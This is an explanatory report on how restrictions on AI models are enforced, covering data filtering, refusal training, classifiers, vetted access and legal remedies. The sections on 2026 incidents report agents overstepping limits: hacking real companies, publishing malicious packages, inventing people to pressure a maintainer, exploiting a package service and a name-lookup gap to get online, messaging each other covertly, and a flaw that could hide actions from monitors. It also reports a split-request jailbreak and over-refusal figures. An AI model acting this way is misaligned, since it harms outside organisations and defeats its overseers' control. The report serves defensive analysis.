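But a filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the tested models the abstract that contained each answer. The filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering, which is a reason to combine it with filtering. However, no defence withstood the combination of further training and supplied information.

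For an agent with a search tool, filtering therefore works only as long as the missing information is hard to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search can find it, a person could run the search without the model's help. They also suggest that a provider could make use of this weakness by keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users, which would make the restriction an ordinary access control.

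### Filtering parts of documents

A document filter discards a whole article because of a few dangerous passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. In one version, the model can read an unwanted token as context but does not learn to predict it. In a stricter version, a placeholder replaces the token.

They chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as a neighbouring subject to keep, because their models were too small to have truly dangerous abilities. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how poorly each one predicted medical text, a quantity called the loss. Suppose a filtered model trained with computing power *C* has the same loss as an unfiltered model trained with *C*′. The slowdown is then

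*C* / *C*′

Replacing tokens left the largest model able to predict medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about 1/30 of the computing power.

The loss can exaggerate the effect, since the method directly prevents the model from learning to predict those tokens. But the largest models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable decline in biology or other subjects. The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models, although the largest tested had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems.

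### What filtering doesn't suit

Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular facts. If they are right, filtering could not have prevented an agent from deleting a database during a code freeze, because doing so took no special knowledge.

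Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. For medicine, this is evidence against the worry that a model has to understand a danger to refuse to help with it.

Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A general assistant can manage without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, but removing knowledge of software flaws would also make it worse at finding and fixing them.

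Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers do some basic data filtering, but it may have little to do with dangerous capabilities. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

### Refusal training

Refusal training leaves the ability in place and teaches the model when not to use it. The developer writes a policy, collects requests that it allows and requests that it forbids, and rewards responses that follow it. The requests include jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

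OpenAI reports average scores from 0 to 1 for requests about biology:

| Requests | What the score measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | Safe response | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Both harmless and harmful uses | Safe response | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Harmless | No unnecessary refusal | 0.989 | 0.978 |

Astra responded more safely but refused slightly more harmless requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate Astra's advantage, because OpenAI's system card describes jailbreak tests built from prompts meant to defeat earlier models.

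A specialised model shows that retraining can reverse most of a model's refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced cybersecurity requests that each version completed. These included requests to bypass logins and to combine several flaws into one attack.

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the service's safeguards | 1.5% |
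| GPT-5.6 Sol without them | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained further from Sol to refuse less | 95.0% |

Removing the service's safeguards made almost no difference, because the model itself still refused. The safeguards may have blocked many of the same requests, so this result doesn't show that they were weak. Some of the rise to 95.0% may come from new skills, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to perform better as well as to refuse less. Even so, the difference suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol already had much of the ability and had been trained to refuse.

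Refusals can also depend on the prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt and 99.53% with the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat service. A business that builds on the model without such a prompt therefore gets less restrained behavior.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

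Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, have identical weights. Fable is open to general users and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

Anthropic describes how Fable handles a cybersecurity request:

1. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on anything related to cybersecurity.
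2. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, examines that traffic. Its judgement and the probe's together determine whether to block the conversation.
3. On most interfaces, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead.

With safeguards off, Mythos produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts in a test based on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Fable uses the same weights but adds classifiers around them. The classifiers intervened consistently in all of Anthropic's cybersecurity capability tests, so Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

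Screening everyone's traffic produces false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 10,000 is malicious, and a single classifier catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 99 malicious ones and about 10,000 innocent ones. To reduce such errors, providers add further checks before blocking. Anthropic accepts that Fable still blocks some legitimate work. Fable is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where attackers more often search.

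Outside testers found the safeguards hard but not impossible to get around. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable and never obtained a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, its testers produced one by asking Fable for pieces that looked harmless and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well unaided. The result still points to a limitation of classifiers, which evaluate the requests they receive but may have no information about how the pieces will be used.

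According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's testers found a single jailbreak that bypassed earlier safeguards on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had provided.

Combining refusals with classifiers helps most when they fail on different requests. If a model fails to refuse 8.5% of jailbreaks and a classifier misses 10%, only 0.85% would get past both if their errors were independent, but up to 8.5% would if the errors overlapped. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that they are less likely to fail on the same requests.

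### Staged and verified access

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra partly by limiting who could use its full abilities. Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the widely available version of the model reviews code and writes patches but refuses more advanced requests, such as building a demonstration exploit. OpenAI initially limited advanced work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to defenders through its Daybreak programme. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. Starting with a small group limits how many people could misuse the model while OpenAI is still correcting its safeguards.

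To admit someone to Daybreak, OpenAI checks their identity, restricts them to approved uses and requires a legal attestation. Since September 2026 it has also required individual users to have a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful. The login check is an enforced restriction, while the promise to test only authorised systems is a conventional one. OpenAI lists stolen accounts and approved users who exceed their permitted scope as threats, so it monitors approved users too.

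Anthropic runs similar verification programmes for Mythos 5.1. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that only certain US organisations had access at launch.

### When anyone can download the weights

All these service controls work because each request must pass through the provider's computers. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machine, where there is no account to suspend and no classifier unless they install one. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5.1, it would also publish Mythos 5.1. A licence could forbid misuse, but the developer could not recall the copies.

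Anyone who holds a model's weights can change them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore advises developers to assess both the model they release and the range of modified models that others might make from it. Tamper resistance is a model's ability to keep its safeguards through such changes. The framework concludes that the safeguards currently available for weights typically fail when testers try the full range of possible modifications.

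Few developers publish evidence on whether their models resist tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found no tampering tests in the technical reports for most leading open models. It identified only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported having tested this by deliberately training the model for harm before release. Proposed defences are also hard to compare because researchers have tested them against different attacks and measured success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests, which its developers ran on 21 open models, including some with added defences.

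Filtering training data has given the most durable protection so far, but it is unclear how much it would hinder a determined attacker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that even thousands of steps of further training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing power is cheap, but expect good training material to be the main obstacle. The dataset and tests they used cost their creators more than $200,000, and they estimate that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. That would deter many amateurs, though probably not a well-funded group. Once someone had assembled the material, others could copy it.

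## Can an AI system get around restrictions that are enforced?

The safeguards in a downloaded model fail when a person works to remove them. In 2026, AI systems also got past restrictions that nobody had asked them to attack, usually because the restrictions blocked a task. In two incidents at OpenAI, agents got past technical barriers. In two others, reported by Anthropic and AISI, the agents had open internet access, and only wording kept them away from real targets.

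Most of these agents were doing hacking exercises in which they had to find a hidden string, as in AISI's study of cheating. Developers often switch off a model's usual safeguards for such tests to measure the most it can do.

| Incident | Intended limit | What upheld the limit | Did agents get past an enforced limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, disclosed July 2026 | No internet access | A sentence in the prompt | No |
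| AISI's hacking test, July 2026 | Attacks on the simulated networks only | A list of targets in the prompt | No |
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, July 2026 | No internet access except to install software | A network block with one permitted service | Yes, through unknown flaws in that service |
| OpenAI's training run, September 2026 | No live internet access | A web proxy and a filter on name lookups | Yes, by a route that the filter missed |

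### Agents that met only an instruction

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. All six runs involved a test environment from Irregular, a company that builds hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online, and the models did not have to get past any barrier to reach the internet.

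In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its simulated target and attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional one. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It had recognised in all four runs that its target was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the public registry removed it. An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

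The false statement in the prompt may have made the damage worse. If a developer tells a model that it can't reach the internet, the model has a reason to treat whatever it reaches as part of the simulation. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. AISI's experience gives some reason to doubt this.

AISI left the internet connection open in its test so that agents could download tools. According to OpenAI (2026), whose models took part, the prompt named the simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but it contained no rule about how they could use the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions involving real people or services. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious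 code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

Neither Anthropic's models nor those in AISI's test broke an enforced limit of the test itself, but they did get past some limits set by other people. The organisations that Claude attacked had weak protections, such as passwords, and the agent in AISI's worst case got around some of GitHub's network restrictions.

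Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day it found the first signs of trouble. It plans to monitor test runs more closely and vet the companies that supply test environments more strictly. AISI is adding detailed network controls, which it already used in its other evaluations, and monitoring that can block an action during a run. It will also require staff to justify internet access for each test.

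### Barriers with a gap

OpenAI had blocked the agents that attacked Hugging Face from connecting directly to the internet. They could reach only an internal service that fetched software packages for them, according to OpenAI (2026), which disclosed the breach on 21 July. That service, a third-party product called Artifactory, was connected to the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in it and used them to get online.

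According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was responsible for most of the activity. The exercise had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before. Agents stuck on a task began looking for answers elsewhere. OpenAI intended them to work separately, but they used the package service to leave each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

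The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. None of this improved their scores. Most of them already had the hidden string but wrongly reasoned that the grading program would also check how they had found it.

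The barrier had failed weeks earlier. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who responded to a July outage of the package service didn't know how significant this was. They rebuilt the service, and agents were back online the same day.

Their training led several agents to refuse to take part after they read the messages about Hugging Face. Another hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO". When agents can share what they find, a few that ignore a rule can undo the restraint of the rest.

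The usual safeguards would probably have made the attack much less likely. In a later test, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. Its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made in hindsight. Fortune (2026) reports that two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the incident, but that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July.

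OpenAI has since made its sandboxes more isolated and added network controls so that one compromised service can't by itself give an agent internet access. It also paused some training and now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation.

The September incident involved a simpler gap. OpenAI was training a model to find information using a stored copy of the web. On 20 September, after its searches had failed, the model tried to contact a public chatbot. The proxy blocked the request, but the model reached the chatbot by a route that the filter on name lookups didn't cover. It sent the chatbot a series of questions, most of them about the task, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

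The incident did little damage, but it undermined OpenAI's argument that the training was safe, because that argument assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. The run also failed to stop automatically, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The training already penalised this behaviour, but the penalty didn't prevent it.

OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, and limited name lookups to an approved list. Training resumed on 1 October.

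### Barriers that held

One of the clearest successes for an enforced restriction came during AISI's test, when a GitHub user who was suspicious of the agent's code ran it inside a container, a type of sandbox. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which summarises AISI's technical report, says that Mythos 5 briefly had full control inside the container and looked for GitHub credentials. It found none, and AISI saw no evidence that it escaped the container.

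AISI's own sandbox also kept the agents away from the institute's other systems. This is weaker evidence, because AISI says no agent tried to break out.

Another barrier seems to have stopped AI agents from breaking into a US government website. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that, according to the evaluation group Transluce, agents that appeared to be OpenAI's tried to hack a Department of Education site and failed. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no sign of any effect on its site or databases.

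OpenAI's experience with a model that works for long periods is also encouraging. After several incidents, OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use and rebuilt its safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions, since a series of permitted steps can still lead to a forbidden result. IT Brief UK reports that the new controls caught far more unwanted actions, and that OpenAI considered the ones they missed low in severity. In one case, the model tried to get into other employees' workspaces and failed.

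These cases can't be used to calculate how often enforced restrictions hold. Barriers that work are rarely reported, and a run without an incident doesn't show whether the agent tested the barrier, so Anthropic's six runs with incidents out of 141,006 don't mean that containment worked in all the others. Failures can also go unreported. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes an episode that OpenAI acknowledged only after outside researchers had published it.

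### Where enforcement fails

The simplest failure is a route that nobody checks, which is a failure of complete mediation. In September, OpenAI's proxy worked as intended, but the agent could also send data through name lookups. A default-deny rule is safer than blocking known routes, because it also blocks the ones the operator hasn't thought of. Operators also have to test the rule from inside the sandbox, because Anthropic and Irregular were each mistaken about what their machines could reach.

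Agents can also exploit flaws in a service they are permitted to use. OpenAI's package service had internet access that the agents lacked, and they got the service to use that access for them, which made it a confused deputy. Any service that an agent can reach, and that can reach things the agent can't, is therefore part of the barrier, as Anderson found with Honeywell's operating system. Runs that OpenAI wanted to keep apart also shared the package service, which let the agents exchange messages. Saltzer and Schroeder warn against such sharing in their principle of least common mechanism.

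An agent that obtains extra credentials can pass a check that is working correctly. The agents in the July breach found 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed online, all with write permission. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public. Removing credentials from the sandbox doesn't solve this if the agent can find others outside, so account owners also need to limit what each credential permits and revoke any that leak.

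Finally, a restriction can fail because the agent can change the settings that enforce it. IT Brief UK describes a model that started a second coding agent with a flag that turns off approval prompts and sandboxing, though it didn't need the flag for the job. The problem is more serious when an agent gains administrator access, because settings it previously couldn't change then hold only if it chooses to leave them alone. Monitoring has the same weakness. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors.

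### Why enforcement depends on who tests it

A barrier with an undiscovered flaw still stops anyone who can't find the flaw. OpenAI tested its sandbox before the July breach, but the tests did not reveal the flaws that the agents later used.

Suppose a barrier has one flaw, and an agent finds it in one run out of 10,000. Over 1,000 independent runs, the chance that at least one agent gets through is about 10%. If a more capable model finds the flaw in one run out of 1,000, the chance rises to about 63%, although the barrier is the same. If agents can share what they learn, as OpenAI's did, one success may let the rest through.

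During the September pause, OpenAI used its own agents as testers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes agents escaping from hardened virtual machines, finding new paths to the internet and communicating between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The company had already cut most of its training systems' internet connections, but had kept some for services such as logging and authentication. The agents found flaws in almost every one of these, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its most advanced models without internet access.

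In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says the testers found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out routes that take more effort or flaws that only a more capable model would find. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the flaws they reported. An operator who calls a limit enforced should therefore be able to say which systems have tried to break it and how hard they tried, and should repeat the tests with each more capable model.

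### Configuration errors or rising capability?

Many of the incidents look like ordinary configuration errors. Anthropic considers its own closer to an operational failure than a training failure, since Claude went online through an open path and used basic hacking methods. OpenAI's models broke into a real website because of a similar mistake at Irregular, and OpenAI stresses that this wasn't a sophisticated escape. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorts the year's headlines into four kinds of failure and traces three to infrastructure. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout compares such incidents to an overlooked network connection that bypasses a firewall, a problem security teams have faced for decades.

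The other reading is that such errors used to be tolerable and no longer are. Some of the best evidence for this comes from AISI, which had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The results also differed sharply between models. By AISI's figures, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models took none in 44. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents reused accounts and files left by earlier ones. The difference may also reflect Mythos 5's training as well as its ability.

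Some advocates of this reading make claims that go beyond the evidence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, said that agents had taken over "a large part of OpenAI". The company's own account describes administrator access to one research cluster, which is serious but narrower. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. None of the incidents came close to what he forecast.

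Both readings fit the facts, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem is configuration, an operator can find the open route and close it, which would have prevented the incidents at Irregular however capable the models were. The Hugging Face breach is harder to explain this way, because the agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the supplier knew about. The flaws OpenAI's testers found in almost every remaining service suggest that some gaps will remain even after careful configuration. Operators therefore also have to limit what an agent can gain from a single gap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) argues that monitoring, training and containment all have to improve as models become more capable.

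It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary use. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in the summer that two companies' disclosures don't establish an industry pattern. More disclosures have followed, and OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. But the four main incidents all happened in testing or training, and the hacking tests ran with reduced safeguards. An ordinary business usually gets a model with more safeguards switched on, but it may check its network and credentials less carefully than an AI company does.

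## Can law or contract make a conventional restriction binding?

If a technical barrier fails or never existed, the owner of a website or model may still have a legal claim against a person or company, though not against the agent. Courts usually act only after a breach, and the owner must first detect it, prove who was responsible and persuade the court to order a remedy, such as damages or an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it).

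The prospect of a remedy can still prevent a breach. A company that cares only about money complies when the penalty, multiplied by the probability of having to pay it, exceeds what the company would gain by breaking the rule. If the gain is $1 million and the penalty is $5 million, the company complies only if it expects more than a 20% chance of paying. Even a very large penalty therefore deters very little if nobody can detect breaches.

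### robots.txt in US copyright law

Ziff Davis, the publisher of Mashable and CNET, is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles. One of its claims relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a "technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure qualifies if visitors ordinarily have to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. A password requirement is a simple example.

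Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan rejected this claim on 15 December 2025. He called robots.txt directives "merely requests" because a crawler needs only to disregard them to open the page. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the passage.

Ziff Davis then tried to add allegations that reputable companies configure their crawlers to obey robots.txt by default, that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to rely on the file, and that OpenAI reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it after employees found that compliance hindered their work. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, assumed that all this was true and still refused the amendment. He reasoned that robots.txt affects a crawler only if the crawler's maker chooses to heed it, and that it remains a request rather than a control even if the industry habitually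 heeds it.

This is very close to the test for an enforced restriction. But the ruling comes from one trial judge and covers one claim, so other courts don't have to follow it, and it doesn't settle whether copying the articles infringed copyright.

The same statute can protect a technical barrier. Reddit sued SerpApi, a company that scrapes Google's search results, which include snippets of Reddit posts. Google tries to keep scrapers out with a system called SearchGuard. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court accepted SearchGuard as a measure that controls access, and rejected the argument that it couldn't be one because people can still see the same content. The court was deciding only whether Reddit's claim could go ahead, so SerpApi may still win. Even so, adding an imperfect block may give a website a legal claim that robots.txt alone would not.

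### What the EU's code asks of crawlers

Robots.txt has more legal force in the European Union. EU copyright law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not reserved that right. For material on the web, the reservation has to be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

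The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet this duty. Signatories to its copyright chapter commit to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and not to circumvent technical measures such as paywalls. The commitments concern crawling for training data, so they don't resolve the argument over user-triggered fetchers such as ChatGPT-User.

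A crawler can ignore robots.txt as easily in Europe as anywhere else, but a signatory whose crawler did so would be breaking a commitment it had made to a regulator. A provider that hadn't signed would still have to respect rights reservations under the Act. A regulator can also demand internal records, which could show whether a page ended up in a training set.

### Site terms and agents in a customer's account

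Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity concerns an agent that enters a site with a customer's login. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

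Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (the name a program sends when it requests a page) that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity had agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024, then resumed it by disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

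Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that the Assistant had entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself and in breach of Amazon's terms of service. On 9 March 2026 the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon itself had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

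The appeal court, the Ninth Circuit, disagreed on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026). The hacking statute applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, which the judges took to mean entering the system. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the user's browser communicated directly with Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never did, so on the evidence so far the user entered the system, with the Assistant's help. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* adds a second ground, the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for using a browser that Amazon objected to.

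Amazon has a reasonable complaint, since a customer's right to access an account doesn't obviously include a right to bring in software Amazon has refused. But a hacking law is a severe way to enforce that refusal. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* that it had joined the American Civil Liberties Union in urging the court to reject Amazon's broader interpretation of the law.

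The ruling is also narrow, because it depends on which machine contacts Amazon. A developer whose agent ran on the developer's own servers and logged in from there could not make Perplexity's best argument.

The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then amended its lawsuit. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the trial judge had removed parts of the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

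For now, the hacking laws give a site's terms little extra legal force when the agent works through the customer's own browser. Amazon can still treat its terms as a contract with the customer and close the account of anyone who breaks them, though it loses a shopper each time. It can also try to detect and block the agent, which is difficult when the agent doesn't identify itself.

### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

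A supplier that negotiates a contract directly with its customer seems better placed than a website to make a restriction binding, because the customer has signed and both sides know exactly what the rule is. Much can still go wrong, as in Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department (now also called the Department of War).

According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the department has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work, since March 2025. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

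In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but insisted on keeping the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The clause would therefore have allowed uses that Anthropic considered unsafe.

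The department objected to terms that would constrain it beyond the law, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said other vendors would never hold a veto over it. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

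Anthropic refused a final demand, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, and told military contractors to end all business with it.

#### What Anthropic could enforce itself

The judge called the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically and could not see how the department used the model. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic also can't alter the model or shut it down after delivery, so even if it ended the contract over a breach, it would need the customer or a court to stop the copy already running.

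Anthropic's technical influence comes before delivery, when the company can train Claude to refuse certain requests. The department and its cloud providers can test each new model before approving it. But a trained refusal depends on the model recognising the forbidden use. A request to compare two lists of names could be part of a surveillance programme or a payroll check, and the text may not show which.

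Refusals can also block work that the supplier wants to allow. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this.

#### Two courts, two statutes

On 27 August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also held that the company was not a supply chain risk under the statute Hegseth had cited, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

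The department also relied on a second statute, and won. This law covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. On 25 September an appeal court in Washington held, by two votes to one, that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulating it. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered the motive irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

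Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it suggest. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked. National Law Review similarly argues that an ordinary software supplier could count as a risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying.

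Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree because it has reversed similar rulings before (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

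If the decision stands, a supplier to the US government takes a legal risk by building its limits into the product, the only place where it can enforce them without the customer's cooperation.

The contract had some effect, although Anthropic could not police it. The department spent months trying to remove two restrictions, which suggests that it took them seriously, though it may also have objected on principle to a supplier setting terms. Such a clause would be stronger if violations could be detected, for example by letting an independent auditor inspect usage logs. The customer would still have to want the product enough to accept the clause.

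### Usage policies and open-weight licences

Most customers don't negotiate. They accept the developer's standard usage policy, which typically forbids such things as developing weapons, fraud and malicious hacking. How much the policy can achieve depends on where the model runs:

| Where the model runs | What the developer can observe | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Requests and answers, which detectors can screen as they happen | Block the answer or close the account |
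| A customer's closed system, such as Claude Gov | Almost nothing | End the contract, go to court or withhold the next model |
| Anyone's computer, from downloaded weights | Only what users reveal | End the licence or go to court |

On its own service, the developer can use the policy as grounds for a technical limit, such as banning an account. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse. A ban is an enforced restriction on that account, although its owner may be able to open another. The policy has a fairly modest legal role here, which is to give the developer a contractual right to cut off a customer who might otherwise complain of losing a service they had paid for.

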